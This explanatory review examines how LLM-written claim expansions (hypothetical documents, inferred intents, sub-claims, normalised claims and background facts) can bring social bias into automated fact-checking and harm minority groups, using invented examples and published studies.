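# Social bias in AI-written claim expansions and its effect on minority groups in automated fact-checking

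## Automated fact-checking, claim expansion and social bias

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether statements are true. Most recent systems rely on large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text and write new text in response to instructions. In many of these systems, a model first writes a claim expansion, which is extra text about the claim, such as an imaginary article, a statement of what the claim implies or a list of questions. The system then uses this text in later steps. Language models also learn stereotypes from their training text, so an expansion may introduce an idea about a social group that was not in the claim.

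A biased expansion could lead a fact-checking system to the wrong verdict. In an invented example, someone in a small town posts, "Eastfield primary school turned away three Roma families this autumn." (The Roma are an ethnic minority who live across Europe.) The claim is about what one school did, so the relevant evidence would be an admissions record or a local news story. But before the search begins, the model adds a sentence with no basis in the post: "Schools often report that Roma parents leave places unclaimed." A search on the combined text would tend to return articles about truancy and enrolment. A model working from those articles could conclude that the families never applied and label the post misleading, even though the school may well have turned them away. It is not known how often real systems make this kind of mistake.

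### From a post to a label

Automated fact-checking systems differ in detail but follow a fairly settled order. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a long-running series of shared research tasks, lists the usual steps: find the claims worth checking, see whether someone has already checked them, gather evidence, verify the claim against it, and write a short explanation. Claim expansion, where a system uses it, usually comes just before the search for evidence.

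Far more claims circulate than anyone could check, so a system first scores each one for check-worthiness, or how much it deserves a check, and drops those with low scores. It can then look for an earlier fact-check, which takes little effort and is often enough because misleading claims tend to be repeated. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) calls old fact-checks highly effective as evidence, though researchers treat their use as cheating because a new claim may have none.

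For the claims that remain, typical systems have a language model write the search queries. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) describes HerO, an openly available system that came second in a 2024 fact-checking contest. HerO has the language model Llama 3.1 write hypothetical documents, which are invented passages in the style of a fact-check, and uses them to search a store of real sentences. This helps because a claim is short and may be worded differently from the evidence, while an invented passage contains more of the vocabulary that a real article would use. HerO first matches words, then reorders the results by closeness of meaning. It writes a question to go with each retrieved sentence and uses these question-and-answer pairs to choose a verdict: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. It seldom abstains; when Bakke and Heggelund ran a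 smaller version on 500 claims, it judged 334 refuted, 142 supported and only 12 "not enough evidence".

Other systems expand a claim by splitting it into smaller ones. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model does this with complex claims before the search, and the verdict step then receives the original claim, the smaller claims and the evidence together.

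The difference between these two designs is easier to see in symbols. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, write the verdict as

Y = f(X, X_meta, C, C_meta)

where X is the claim, X_meta is information about it such as likes and reposts, C is the body of evidence, and C_meta is information about the evidence, such as the credibility of each source. An expansion adds a further term, E, which the model produces from X and from its parametric knowledge, that is, whatever it learned in training. In HerO, E affects which parts of C the search brings back and then drops out. In the design that divides the claim, E also goes directly into f. A stereotype in E would therefore be harder to spot in HerO, because the final step works only from genuine sentences. They might just be the wrong ones.

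After a verdict, a platform may attach a warning, show the post to fewer people or remove it, while a fact-checking organisation is more likely to hand the result to a journalist. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) is based on a February 2026 survey answered by 141 organisations in 71 countries. About 53% had built AI tools into their work, and only 5% used none, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common use, at 77%, was research and information gathering, which could include claim expansion, though the figure doesn't show how common expansion is. Only 6% expected AI to take the lead within three years. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, and many of them also wanted a human to check anything before it was published. One complained that platforms' AI "only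 get programmed sort of in one part of the world" and then misreads questions from everywhere else.

X, formerly Twitter, has automated much more of the work. Its Community Notes programme lets volunteers attach corrections to posts, and since September 2025 it has let outside software propose them too. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work for X, report that one AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed publicly in June 2026. Candidate posts are ones where users have requested a note or asked X's chatbot whether something is true. A separate model predicts which posts will get a successful note and discards about five in six posts from the largest feed. Two language models then research and draft notes, and other models discard weak drafts.

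Human volunteers still rate each note, and X shows it only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. On some posts, they can also suggest changes to a model's draft, a process that *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines. This is a real check, but it comes late. Raters see a finished note and its sources, so they can easily miss evidence that the search never found. On 42% of the posts with a successful note, no human had proposed one.

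### What counts as social bias

A system shows social bias when it systematically describes or treats social groups differently without a factual justification. A standard example in Guo, Guo and colleagues' survey *Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is a model that assumes doctors are men and nurses are women. Bakke and Heggelund use "bias" more broadly to mean any consistent pattern in a model's output, such as a tendency to write against claims rather than for them. That tendency is a social bias only if it disadvantages some groups more than others.

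A raw difference in verdicts between groups is weak evidence of bias, because the groups' statements may differ in how often they are true. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) used part of LIAR, a collection of statements rated by the American site PolitiFact. In that part, 57% of the statements from speakers with a female job title (such as "chairwoman") were false, against 44% for male titles. The female set had only 110 statements, too few to conclude much from the gap, but a perfectly accurate system would still have marked a larger share of the women's statements false. To find bias, one has to either keep the statement fixed and change only the group, or compare the system's errors across groups rather than its verdicts.

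Researchers divide the harm from such bias into representational harm, which concerns how a group is portrayed, and allocational harm, which concerns what it receives or loses. In the Eastfield example, the sentence about Roma parents does representational harm if it reaches readers, for example because the system copies it into the published explanation. The warning label does allocational harm because the post loses readers and the families lose a chance to have their complaint heard publicly. Allocational harm can occur without representational harm. HerO uses its invented passages to search, not to inform the public, so a stereotype in one of them might deprive someone of a fair verdict without ever reaching a reader. Checking the published explanations for offensive language would not detect such a stereotype.

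### Subjects, authors and audiences

A minority group can be the subject of a claim, its author, or part of the audience that a false claim reaches. Neumann and colleagues base their account of justice in fact-checking on nearly the same division. These roles can overlap, as when a Roma mother posts about her children's school. She is both author and subject, and her neighbours are the audience. But each role requires a different test. Changing the group named in the claim tests how a system treats subjects, while changing the author's name or job title tests how it treats authors. Neither change tests the effect on audiences, which requires knowing who saw the post.

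Systems can also make two kinds of error. A false flag, or false positive, is a claim that the system marks false or misleading when it is neither. A missed flag, or false negative, is a false or misleading claim that the system lets pass. A verdict of "not enough evidence" on a true claim is not a false flag, though it may do little to help the author. On a false claim, it amounts to a missed flag if the platform takes no action.

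Both false flags and missed flags can harm minorities. A false flag on the Eastfield post damages the author's credibility, discredits the families' complaint and keeps a true fact from other parents who may be about to apply. If the post had instead falsely said that Roma children brought measles to the school, and the expansion had made this sound likely, a missed flag would harm the same families. Such harm can be very serious. Neumann and colleagues cite rumours on WhatsApp that led mobs to murder the people named in them.

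Treating a group's posts leniently does not necessarily help the group. American conservatives complained that Facebook's misinformation labels were politically biased, and Facebook reportedly relaxed its standards for some conservative sources. Neumann and colleagues point out that this harms conservative readers, who are now more likely to see misinformation. Similarly, if members of a minority mostly read one another, leniency would protect those who post but expose their readers to more misinformation.

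Errors at different stages also compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that the selection step picks up 80% of the false claims about a majority group and 60% of those about a minority, and that the verdict step then catches 90% and 80% of the false claims that reach it. The whole system flags 72% of the false claims about the majority and 48% of those about the minority. This 24-point gap is wider than the gap at either step, and an audit of the verdict step alone would find a gap of only 10 points.

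### Measured links and missing ones

For the Eastfield story to happen, the model must add a stereotype, the stereotype must change the evidence, the evidence must change the verdict, and the wrong verdict must reach people and hurt them. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly one at a time and in different systems.

Plenty of evidence shows that language models contain stereotypes. Guo and colleagues drew on about 200 papers, but they cover language models in general rather than the text that models write while checking claims. The best evidence on how biased expansions affect retrieval and verdicts comes from Bakke and Heggelund, who told the model to slant its hypothetical documents for or against each claim. About half the evidence that HerO retrieved changed with the slant, but the verdicts barely changed, and no label's share moved by more than four percentage points. This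 is a reason to doubt that a biased expansion usually does much damage, although the study tested a slant towards "true" or "false" rather than for or against a social group.

Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested whether the gender of the person making a claim affects a model's verdict, but without claim expansion or retrieved evidence. They took 8,243 statements from the LIAR dataset, wrote each speaker's job title in neutral, male and female forms, and asked six models whether the statement was true. Depending on the model, between 10% and 35% of statements received different labels across the three versions. Those figures probably overstate the effect of gender, since a model that samples its answers will sometimes give different answers to an identical prompt. Consistent leanings are better evidence of a gender effect. Five of the six models had one, but the leanings were small, and the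 strongest was against men.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. The AI notes did well overall, and critical raters were less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). But critical raters were more likely to call them unnecessary (37% against 26%), often because the model had mistaken a joke, satire or a personal opinion for a factual claim. Such notes look like false flags, and they might fall more heavily on communities whose humour the model handles badly. Li and Bakker broke their results down by topic, format and raters' politics, but not by the poster's social group.

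The last step, in which a wrong verdict harms a group, is supported mainly by argument. Neumann and colleagues describe who could be harmed and how one might measure the harm, but they report no measurements of their own. A search of the preprint literature found no study that traces a stereotype from an expansion, through evidence and verdict, to the people affected.

Combining the separate results cannot fill the gap, partly because averages may hide the cases that matter. The largest shift that Bakke and Heggelund measured was four points on 500 claims, a net change of 20 verdicts. The average would be the same whether those verdicts were scattered at random, with little effect on any one group, or mostly concerned the same small community, where they would matter a great deal.

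## How language models expand a claim

Claim expansion is meant to solve other problems besides evidence that is worded differently from the claim. A claim with several parts may be only partly right. An accurate claim may mislead because of what it leaves out, and the claim in a social media post may be hard to find among hashtags and jokes. Researchers have responded with several types of claim expansion: hypothetical documents, inferred intent, sub-questions and sub-claims, normalised claims, and background facts that a model writes from memory.

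An invented example that names no social group is useful for comparing ways to expand a claim: "Harwick council has closed three of the town's five libraries since 2020."

### Hypothetical documents

*HerO at AVeriTeC* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes HerO, a system built for AVeriTeC, which is a collection of real-world claims with a store of web pages to search. HerO prompts Llama 3.1 to write a passage from a fact-checking article that supports the claim, refutes it, finds too little evidence or presents conflicting evidence. The model therefore chooses a verdict without any evidence. HerO repeats the request until it has eight different passages. For the library claim, one passage might read, "Council records show that Harwick shut three branches between 2021 and 2023 after a cut to its budget." The dates and the budget cut are made up, but words like "branches" and "budget"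 could still match a real article.

For the word-matching step, HerO combines the claim with the passages and uses BM25, a standard formula for ranking text by shared words, to pick 10,000 sentences from the store. To reorder them by meaning, it converts texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar when the texts mean similar things, and keeps the ten sentences closest to

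v = [g(c) + g(d₁) + … + g(d₈)] / 9

where c is the claim, d₁ to d₈ are the passages, and g converts a text into its embedding. The claim contributes one ninth of this average and the model's own text contributes the other eight. Averaging should dilute a guess that appears in only one passage, but not an assumption that all eight share.

A smaller Llama model writes the questions for these ten sentences. A version of Llama 3.1 that the researchers fine-tuned for this task then reads the claim and the question-and-answer pairs, and writes a justification before it picks a verdict.

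One published example is the claim that Hunter Biden had no experience in Ukraine or in energy when he joined the board of the gas company Burisma. The model's passage acknowledged this and then described his other experience. The retrieved evidence was more direct, and HerO's verdict was "supported".

The measured gain from the passages is fairly small. Yoon and colleagues scored how closely the retrieved sentences resembled evidence that human annotators had found. Searching with the claim alone scored 0.26, and adding the passages raised this to 0.28. Reordering the results by meaning had made a bigger difference, from 0.187 to 0.26. They did not report how much the passages changed the accuracy of the verdicts.

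HerO 2, described in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025), still uses the technique, as did the organisers' baseline system for that year's contest. HerO 2 also has a model condense each retrieved document into a paragraph and rewrite the paragraph as an answer to a question. It therefore bases its verdict on paraphrases, whereas the original HerO used real sentences from the documents. A model's assumptions can enter through these paraphrases as well as through the expanded claim.

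### Whether the passages are guesses or memories

The gain is usually explained by the invented passage sounding like the evidence. Another possibility is that the model's training data included the evidence, or something very like it. In that case the passage isn't really hypothetical, because the model has partly reproduced the text that the search is meant to find. Yoon, Jung and two colleagues (2025), who also developed HerO, tested for this "knowledge leakage" in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*. They tried seven language models and two ways of adding a passage to a search, using 6,666 claims from FEVER, which draws its evidence from Wikipedia, 693 from SciFact, which uses abstracts of scientific papers, and 3,563 from AVeriTeC.

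To detect leakage, they split each generated passage into sentences and removed any that merely repeated the claim. GPT-4o-mini then compared each remaining sentence with every piece of gold evidence, the evidence that the dataset's annotators had approved. They counted a claim as matched if the gold evidence entailed at least one generated sentence, meaning that the sentence had to be true given the evidence. The share of matched claims ranged from 27.6% to 83.5%, depending on the dataset, model and method.

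On average, expansion improved retrieval and verdicts on all three datasets, mostly in the matched claims. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini with HyDE, the method that averages embeddings as HerO does. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the system's uses of the label that are correct) with recall (the share of cases deserving the label that receive it). Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores over all labels.

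| Dataset | Claim alone, all claims | With passage, matched claims | With passage, unmatched claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 53.1 | 57.8 | 41.9 |
| SciFact | 51.2 | 57.1 | 48.9 |
| AVeriTeC | 33.9 | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The comparison can't establish that expansion does harm whenever the model lacks the answer, because the first column covers all the claims and the last covers only the unmatched ones. Unmatched claims may be more obscure, and a search with the claim alone might have done just as badly on them. The matching rule is also loose, since a single bland but true sentence is enough for a match. Yoon and colleagues say that they have not traced any passage back to particular training data.

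Even so, the results give good reason to doubt that the benchmark gains carry over to local or recent claims. Llama 3.1's training data probably includes a lot about Hunter Biden and nothing about Harwick's libraries. For the Harwick claim, the model would have to fill the passage with what usually happens when councils close libraries.

### Inferred intent

Better search doesn't help with a claim that is accurate but misleading. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) gives the example of a politician who says that unemployment has reached a 50-year low and that this shows the government's policies are working. The figure is right, but most of the new jobs are part-time or gig work, and many people have given up looking for work. The paper's system, TRACER, is an add-on that checks for omissions like these. Another fact-checking system first retrieves evidence, reaches a verdict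 and writes a justification, and TRACER then reassesses the result.

TRACER begins with evidence alignment. A trained classifier labels each sentence of evidence "presented" if the claim states or clearly implies it, and "hidden" if it doesn't. The classifier was right 94% of the time. Only the hidden sentences move on to the next step.

In the next step, intent generation, a specially trained version of GPT-4o-mini uses the claim and the evidence to write an inferred intent, which is the conclusion the claim is likely to convey. For the library claim, this might be "Harwick council is neglecting its public services."

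The last step before the new verdict is causality analysis. A model writes yes-or-no questions about the inferred intent and turns them into assumptions that the intent depends on, such as "The council could have afforded to keep the libraries open." TRACER keeps an assumption if the model judges that the intent would be less likely were the assumption false. It then searches the hidden evidence for sentences that support or contradict the assumption. A report that central government had halved the council's grant, for example, would contradict it. A model then receives all of this in a final prompt and can change the verdict from "true" to "half-true".

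Three of the five Harwick libraries would still have closed, as the claim said. The claim would be misleading only if it accused the council of neglect, and that accusation appeared only in the model's expansion.

Tang and colleagues write that TRACER revisits claims, "particularly those initially labeled as true". It keeps the first verdict unless it finds a critical omission, in which case it changes the verdict to half-true or false. So if the model infers too much from a claim already labeled true, TRACER is likely to flag the claim wrongly.

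The test data suggest, but don't prove, that such errors could be common. Tang and colleagues built a dataset called PolitiFact-Hidden from 14,994 claims that PolitiFact had checked. They labeled a claim true only if it had PolitiFact's top rating, and merged "mostly true" and "half true" into one half-true label. Of the 2,000 test claims, which date from 2020 to 2025, 1,501 were false, 406 half-true and 93 true.

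Adding TRACER to the HiSS system raised overall accuracy from 78.3% to 81.9%. Recall on half-truths rose from 37.9% to 66.8%, while precision changed little, from 53.7% to 55.3%. These percentages imply that TRACER found about 117 more half-truths and wrongly labeled about 87 more claims as half-truths. Only the true claims among those 87 would be false flags, and the published figures don't show how many there were. F1 on true claims rose slightly, from 44.7 to 46.6, which is mildly reassuring. But F1 dropped to 43.6 when Tang and colleagues ran TRACER with Llama 2, and with 93 true claims neither change means much.

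The causality step seems to prevent some errors. Without it, TRACER was slightly better at spotting half-truths (an F1 of 61.2 against 60.5), but its macro-F1 over all three labels fell from 65.7 to 61.7. Tang and colleagues attribute this drop to more false positives.

A more basic problem is knowing whether an inferred intent is correct. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference intents for PolitiFact-Hidden after reading PolitiFact's rulings, which explain what was wrong with each claim. It then screened them for quality, and in a sample of 100, two human annotators nearly always confirmed the intents it had approved. However, an intent counted as plausible as long as the claim did not contradict it. This standard is so loose that both "Harwick council is neglecting its public services" and "Harwick council wants to sell the buildings to developers" would meet it. None of the checks established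 what the speaker had meant or what ordinary readers had understood. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that real claims can be vague or have several intents.

Nair's 2025 MIT thesis, *Multi-Stage LLM Reasoning for Automated Detection and Classification of High-Impact Misinformation*, describes another system of the same kind as TRACER. It uses a model to list a post's explicit and implicit claims, its rhetorical tactics and the questions it raises about missing context. On tweets where expert fact-checkers agreed with one another, the system matched them 92.6% of the time. Where they disagreed, it was designed to send the post to a human, which is a sensible precaution because implied meanings are often open to dispute.

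### Sub-questions and sub-claims

A model can also split a claim into parts and check each one. The library claim contains at least three: Harwick had five libraries in 2020, three have closed since, and the council closed them. Some systems phrase the parts as questions instead, such as "How many libraries did Harwick have in 2020?"

Splitting a claim into parts may help a system catch an error it would overlook when judging the whole claim at once. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong support for two parts of a claim can mask evidence against a third.

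*ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tree of Evidence, a current method that grows a tree with the claim at its root. The method searches for evidence on the claim, then scores from 0 to 1 how likely the claim is to be true and how reliable that judgement is. It always splits the original claim into sub-claims, and it splits any sub-claim whose reliability score is below 0.7. For each split, a language model writes two to four sub-claims on different aspects, such as place, identity, quantity, cause or background, and gives them weights that add up to one. The method searches for evidence on each sub-claim and passes the scores back up the tree. A final truth score above 0.6 means "true", below 0.4 means "false", and anything in between means "uncertain".

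The weights can change the verdict. ToE normally combines the scores with a trained network, but its fallback rule, a weighted average, is easier to follow. Suppose that the model splits the library claim into "Harwick had five libraries in 2020", "three have closed since" and "the council closed them to save money", and that these score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 with equal reliability. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the result is 0.62, or "true". With weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the same evidence gives 0.55, or "uncertain". The model added the part about saving money, which the original claim never mentioned, because cause is one of the aspects it may cover.

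Wang and colleagues tested eight methods on four datasets, using only 50 claims from each dataset per trial. ToE was the most accurate on all four datasets with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, and on two with a smaller model. The researchers also measured the effect of removing some of ToE's search tools, but they did not test it without splitting claims into sub-claims, so how much the splitting contributes to its accuracy is unknown.

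Tests that isolate the effect of splitting a claim have produced conflicting results. On claims involving numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved macro-F1 by 31.6%, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that sub-questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some led the model into side issues. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and cost two to four times as much.

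*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation. Its annotators took 399 complex claims from tweets about breaking news, picked out the evidence for each sub-claim and labelled it. Without splitting, the model's F1 was 0.564 (on a scale from 0 to 1). It rose to 0.627 when the model received the sub-claims, the matching evidence and the annotators' labels, though this score is inflated because the labels give away much of the answer. With labels that a model had predicted, F1 was 0.596 if each sub-claim came with its own evidence, but only 0.434 if the system repeated all the evidence for every sub-claim. Splitting therefore helps when someone has carefully matched evidence to each part, which is hard to automate.

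The rule for combining the parts can also turn one bad sub-claim into a false flag. Under a strict rule that *CREDENCE* sets out, a single refuted sub-claim refutes the whole claim (although the paper elsewhere mentions a majority vote). If a system wrongly refutes each true sub-claim with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it wrongly refutes a true claim with n parts is

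1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, that comes to about 14% for three parts and 19% for four. An unnecessary sub-claim therefore adds risk even when the model has no particular prejudice about its subject. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), some generated sub-claims contain information with no direct bearing on the original claim.

### Normalised claims

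Normalisation rewrites a messy post as a short claim that makes sense by itself and is easier to search with and compare with old fact-checks. *dfkinit2b at CheckThat! 2025* (Anikina, Vykopal and colleagues, 2025) describes work on a shared task covering posts in 20 languages. In its example, a post that repeats "A 40-ton truck lifted by 2,000 drones" three times with a link becomes "Thousands of drones lift a truck." The rewrite is tidier, but it omits the truck's weight and makes the number of drones vaguer.

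Developers usually try to stop models from making things up at this stage. The prompt in *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) forbids speculation and added information, but also tells the model to include more context from the post if the claim doesn't stand alone. These instructions can be hard to reconcile. *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) explains that a stand-alone claim may require the model to work out whom or what the post refers to. For example, if a Harwick resident writes "they've shut another one!!", the model has to decide who "they" are.

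Humans also add and drop details when they reword a claim. The shared task's reference answers are claims as fact-checkers worded them. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2025* (Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak, 2025) discusses a post accusing members of an Indian political party, the AIUDF, of raising pro-Pakistan slogans at Silchar airport. The reference answer is "Pro-Pakistan slogans shouted outside an airport in India", which drops the party and the city and moves the event outside the building. A system that checked this version could correctly find that somebody had shouted such slogans without ever examining the accusation against the party.

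Sawiński and colleagues kept only about a third of the examples in the data. They removed posts whose reference claim was in another language, relied on a missing image or included facts absent from the post, along with examples that breached content rules.

The task's standard scoring method, METEOR, makes matters worse because it measures how closely the wording resembles the reference. For the reference "Dandelion root is able to kill 98% of cancer cells within 48 hours", a version saying that dandelion can *grow* 98% of cancer cells within 4 hours scored 84 out of 100. A correct paraphrase, "Dandelion kills 98% of cancer cells within 2 days", scored 63. In the researchers' manual analysis, having a model review and revise its own answers removed many factual errors. This step did not consistently improve the scores, so a team using METEOR alone would have had no reason to keep it.

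### Background facts from memory

In the most direct type of expansion, a model writes its own evidence. *Interpretable Unified Language Checking* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system designed to detect false claims, stereotypes and hate speech with one set of prompts. It used GPT-3.5 without search. The model first summarised what was suspicious about the claim and then wrote a related "natural" or "social" fact. It then received the claim, the summary and the fact in a second prompt and judged whether the claim was fair.

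For the library claim, the summary might be that the council has cut a public service, and the fact might be "Councils often merge small libraries into larger ones." That fact is true of many places, but it is not evidence about Harwick. It could still lead the model to decide that "closed" was an exaggeration.

When the model wrote a fact before judging a claim, instead of judging it directly, its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 81.0% on climate claims and from 73.4% to 81.0% on health claims. Both results were far better than those of an older system that searched Wikipedia. Part of the gain may have come from the four worked examples in the fact-writing prompt, since the direct prompt had none.

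Zhang and colleagues admit that the "facts" are sometimes not real, and they did not check them systematically because of the cost. The prompt is also written as if something in the claim is suspicious, which is odd because the claim may well be true. For health claims, the model most often wrote a "social" fact, although the researchers meant that category mainly for judgements of fairness.

### Which expansions reach the verdict

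The types differ in where the model's text goes, and so in how an unfounded assumption could affect the result.

| Expansion | Steers the search? | Reaches the verdict step? | What the model has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical document (HerO) | Yes | No | What the evidence will probably say |
| Inferred intent (TRACER) | No, it selects from evidence already found | Yes | What the speaker wants people to believe |
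| Sub-claims (ToE) | Yes | Yes, through their scores | Which parts the claim has and how much each one matters |
| Normalised claim | Yes | Yes, if it replaces the post | Who and what the post refers to, and which details can go |
| Background fact (Zhang and colleagues) | No search | Yes | Which general knowledge applies to this case |

These are features of particular systems, and a developer could easily change them, for example by pasting HerO's invented passages into its verdict prompt or using TRACER's inferred intent to run a new search.

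An assumption used only to guide the search must change the evidence to affect the verdict, and even then the remaining evidence may be enough to correct it. When Bakke and Heggelund deliberately slanted HerO's passages, the verdicts hardly changed. We can infer little from their result about inferred intents or background facts, which go directly to the verdict step. If the evidence is thin, a confident sentence from the model may be the most relevant text available at that step.

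Text that reaches the verdict is easier to inspect. An editor who sees "Harwick council is neglecting its public services" next to a half-true label can tell at once that the resident never said so. Normalisation is an exception, because every later step may treat the rewritten claim as the original. The evidence and the verdict can then match each other but concern a claim that nobody posted.

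## Social biases in what models add about people

A model that expands a claim about people has to infer details the claim leaves out, such as what they meant or why something happened to them. Many researchers have tested whether language models infer different things about different social groups. They mostly used jokes, job suggestions, stories and emergency calls, so each result's relevance here depends on how closely its task resembles claim expansion.

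The table shows several forms this bias can take, using invented expansions of the claim "Eastfield primary school turned away three Roma families this autumn."

| What the model does | Example |
|---|---|
| Replaces the claim's meaning with a stereotype | "The post implies that Roma parents don't value education." |
| Adds a stereotyped detail | "The families had recently arrived in caravans." |
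| Becomes too cautious to be useful | "The Roma are a diverse people, and nobody should generalise about them." |
| Leaves the minority out | "Three families didn't get places at Eastfield primary school." |
| Changes the emotional tone | "Furious Roma parents confronted staff at the school." |
| Fills a gap with a guess about the group | "The school was probably worried about attendance." |
| Reacts to the author's dialect | The model rewrites the post in standard English and changes its meaning. |

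### Replacing the meaning with a stereotype

In *Social Bias Frames* (2019), Sap, Gabriel and colleagues had models read social media posts and write what each one implied about a social group, which is much like writing an inferred intent. For example, the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified. Three paid annotators labelled each of 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. They marked whether the post was offensive and, if it targeted a group, wrote down the stereotypes behind it. The researchers trained GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, on most of the annotated posts and tested them on the rest.

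The models were fairly good at judging whether a post was offensive, with an F1 of about 79 out of 100, but they had trouble stating what it implied. In one joke, a Black pupil throws a paper ball at the bin and misses, and the teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The annotators recognised the stereotype that Black people are good at basketball. GPT-2 wrote "black people are trash", perhaps because the joke contained the word "trash". For a sarcastic post about Hamas winning an election in Gaza, it wrote that Muslims are terrorists, whereas the annotators wrote about Muslims being authoritarian. Sap and colleagues concluded that the model tended to produce generic stereotypes. It usually found the right one only when the post and the stereotype shared words.

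These examples were chosen by hand, so it's unclear how often the mistake happened. The training also pushed the models towards stereotypes, because the annotators' answers contained little else. GPT-2 picked the wrong stereotype, whereas a fact-checking model shouldn't write one at all. Current models are also far better at following a joke, so they may well make this mistake less often.

The human answers were not always reliable either. One writer admitted that all-female casts bothered them but that they had never noticed the hundreds of films with no women. This looks like a joke mocking people who complain about such casts, but the annotators took it to imply that women aren't good actors. The model found no target group, which was arguably the better answer. The reference intents for TRACER have a similar weakness.

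The annotators also guessed whether each author belonged to the group in the post. Most versions of the model never predicted that an author was a member, and the one that did found only 14% of the authors the annotators had marked as members. This matters for inferred intent because a phrase that is an insult from an outsider may be a joke or a complaint from a member of the group. A model that classifies every author as an outsider will sometimes mislabel minority authors' posts as attacks on their own community.

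### Stereotyped details and excessive caution

A hypothetical document about a person may include an invented job or background. In *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested what GPT-3.5 would invent when given only someone's gender, race, religion or sexuality, or a combination of these. They asked it to suggest jobs for the person or to complete sentences such as "The Latino gay man worked as a". Eighteen annotators then checked 11,964 responses, each response read by one annotator, for jobs that matched a stereotype about the person's identity.

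The annotators found stereotypes in 66% of the responses about Latino people, 63% of those about Black people and 49% of those about white people. The rate was 48% when the prompt didn't mention race, partly because such prompts usually mentioned another characteristic. Rates were highest for responses about gay people (71%) and trans women (67%). The overall rate, 67%, is higher than the rate for any racial group or for prompts that didn't mention race, so the published figures don't quite fit together. The differences between groups are probably more trustworthy than the totals.

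Many of these stereotypes were well-meaning. The model suggested jobs such as executive, lawyer and software engineer for white men, but for Black trans women it mostly suggested activism, diversity consulting and work with LGBTQ+ organisations. Stereotypes about "diversity" appeared in 40% of the responses about Black people, compared with 14% when the prompt didn't mention race. Of all responses, 15% were non-committal, such as "A Muslim trans woman is well suited to work as anything." Kotek and colleagues suspect that efforts to stop the model from saying offensive things created a new way of reducing people to their identity.

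Both habits could spoil a search. Suppose someone claims that the Harwick tax office dismissed a Black trans woman for reporting fraud. If the hypothetical documents describe her as a campaigner, the search may return articles about activism and miss the tribunal's ruling on her dismissal. In HerO, a detail shared by all eight hypothetical documents could easily outweigh the mention of the tax office. Vague praise for diversity wouldn't insult anyone, but it would also weaken the query.

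Real claims, however, give a model more information than the prompts Kotek and colleagues used. Those prompts contained almost nothing except the person's identity, so any specific job was likely to look like a comment on that identity. The researchers disagreed among themselves about the ideal response. Some preferred a non-committal answer, and others would have asked about the person's interests. A fact-checking system has an easier option because it can leave the job unstated.

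### Leaving minorities out

Kotek and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write 2,610 stories about couples with particular jobs. About 95% of the couples were a man and a woman, and all the characters had common Western names. No single story is a problem on its own, but the set as a whole is biased.

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of omission by comparing stories written by GPT-4 Turbo with census data for each of four Indian states. The model wrote 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in those states. Half the prompts asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant, and the researchers used the other half to study religion.

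With the simplest prompt, the model heavily overrepresented the "General castes", those outside the government's categories for disadvantaged groups. In stories about births and deaths, their share was 23 to 57 percentage points above their share of the population, depending on the state. The model also overrepresented Hindus in every state and every type of story, although Muslims make up about 14% of India's population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story helped in some states and overcorrected in others.

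Seth and colleagues suspect a "winner-take-all" effect. A model tends to write whatever is most likely, so if 80% of its training text about weddings described Hindu ones, it might write about a Hindu wedding nearly every time. More balanced training data would then help less than one might expect. But the researchers couldn't inspect GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so they inferred the effect from the large amount of text about Indian Muslims available online and the near-absence of Muslims from the stories.

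Social bias in what a model adds could matter even when a claim doesn't mention a minority. Suppose a post says that a new permit rule won't affect weddings in an Indian district, but the rule makes Muslim weddings much harder to arrange. The contrary evidence might be a local report that uses the word *nikah*, the Muslim marriage ceremony. If the model wrote eight hypothetical documents and each had a 14% chance of describing a Muslim wedding, at least one would do so about 70% of the time. If the chance were only 2%, this would fall to about 15%. The search would then be less likely to find the report, and the system could let the false claim pass. These figures assume that the documents are independent, but they come from the same model and prompt, so the real chances of getting at least one would probably be lower.

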